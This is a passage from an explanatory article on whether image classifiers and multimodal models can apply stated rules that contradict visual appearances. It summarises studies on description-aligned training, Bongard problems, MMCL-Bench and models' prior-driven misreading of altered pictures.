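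L = L_cls + λ L_align, where L_align = (1/N²) ‖S_v − S_l‖²

L_cls is the ordinary classification error, λ sets the weight of the extra term, and N is the number of images in a batch. S_v is a table of how similar the network's features are for every pair of images, and S_l is the corresponding table for the descriptions of their categories. Suppose the descriptions of a sparrow and an eagle have a similarity of 0.8, but the network's features for the two pictures have a similarity of only 0.3. The pair adds (0.3 − 0.8)² = 0.25 to the sum each time it appears in the table, and training reduces this by making the features of the two pictures more similar.

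Gowda and colleagues also passed the image features through a frozen part of a language model before the readout, without using any descriptions.

| Test | Labels only | Descriptions in training | Frozen language block |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.8% | 95.1% | 93.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.0% | 77.6% | 74.1% |
| TinyImageNet | 58.7% | 65.6% | 60.0% |
| Non-blonde women (CelebA) | 27.7% | 47.7% | 53.8% |
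| Waterbirds on land | 12.5% | 18.2% | 20.2% |

The first three rows test ordinary object recognition, and the descriptions helped a lot with only one of them. The last two rows test whether the network relies on shortcuts. In the skewed version of CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the training pictures mostly showed blonde women and non-blonde men, so the network could tell women from men by hair colour. Training with descriptions raised accuracy on non-blonde women by 20 percentage points.

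That is a large improvement, but 47.7% is still slightly worse than guessing between two answers. A person sorting these photographs could be asked to ignore hair colour, but the network can't take such an instruction during or after training. The descriptions only shifted its features towards a different arrangement.

It is also doubtful that the meaning of the descriptions explains the improvement. The frozen language block did better on both shortcut tests, although no sentence about women, hair or birds passed through it. The extra processing may have made the shortcuts harder to use for some other reason.

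The language block remains part of the network after training, but the descriptions are used only during training. A network trained with descriptions is then a pure image classifier again, perhaps with better features, and it still can't take in a new rule given in words.

### Do multimodal models follow a rule against appearances?

A multimodal model accepts both pictures and text, so anyone can type in the rule, but the model may not follow it. Even adults who knew the builder rule often broke it when an animal closely resembled one from the other category.

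*Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning* gave models the correct rule for each Bongard problem, along with five labelled pairs of pictures, and asked them to sort the remaining pair. GPT-4o was right 77.5% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 83.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. Both did better on rules about size (93% and 97%) than on rules about spatial arrangement (70% and 74%). Swapping the two sides of each problem hardly changed the overall scores, so the models weren't just repeating memorised answers.

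Claude's score rose to 86.5% when it first tried to write a program to check the rule, and judged the pictures directly only if no program worked. The program serves as f, but a model writes it instead of a person. These models are now old. They could also have used the labelled pairs to sort by resemblance, so the scores don't measure rule-following alone.

Newer models did worse on a harder test. In *MMCL-Bench*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) taught models unfamiliar rules, such as those of a modified board game, and asked them to apply the rules to a new picture. Some rules contradicted what the models had already learned. An answer counted as correct only if it met every item on a checklist. The best model, GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning, solved 32.7% of the rule tasks, or 38.8% when it could work as an agent and recheck its answers. Many failures were near misses, since its answers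 met 76.6% of the individual checklist items across the whole benchmark.

To find out what went wrong, the researchers gave this model 24 of the tasks in several forms.

| What the model received | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| The new picture without the rules | 0% |
| The rules and the new picture, as in the main test | 37.5% |
| The same, plus a written description of the new picture | 62.5% |
| The rules and the picture's contents, all as text | 75% |

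More than half of the failures in the original form seem to come from misreading the pictures rather than misapplying the rules. The rules often came as diagrams, which the model could also misread. The last row shows that problems with applying rules remain even without pictures. Chen, Yin and colleagues report that models sometimes fell back on a familiar rule when the new one contradicted it. The percentages are rough, since they come from only 24 tasks, chosen because they convert easily to text. Text also isn't a neutral substitute for pictures, since *The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities* (2025) found that models generalise differently when the same features are given in words, and tend to favour the feature mentioned first.

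Some of the misreadings in such tests may come from what the model expects to see. In *Believing Is Seeing*, Vankadaru and DuTell (2026) used pictures that contradict a model's expectations, such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder instead of a parrot. Eleven open models gave the answer the picture supports in 64% to 82% of cases. They did so less often when the picture was blurred or the expectation was strong, and these two effects were independent and additive. A clear picture therefore helps, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will report what is there.

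*Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) found that models' wrong answers about altered pictures mostly matched the usual version of the object, and that accuracy fell most when the models had to count. Naming the object in the question had some effect on colour judgements. Xie and Alanwar found that six models were 4 to 9 percentage points less likely to report the true colour of a purple banana, for example, when the question said "banana" instead of "object". But in *CounterCount* (2026), replacing a word like "parrot" with "animal" made almost no difference to how models counted body parts, apparently because recognising the parrot in the picture was enough for them to recall its usual number of legs.

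These models relied on what they had learned about real objects, while the people in the builder experiment were misled by animals they had just practised on. Invented animals have no usual number of legs, so a multimodal model might apply the builder rule more accurately than a rule about parrots. If a model counts two legs on a three-legged parrot, it can apply the rule "more than two legs" correctly and still put the parrot in the wrong category.
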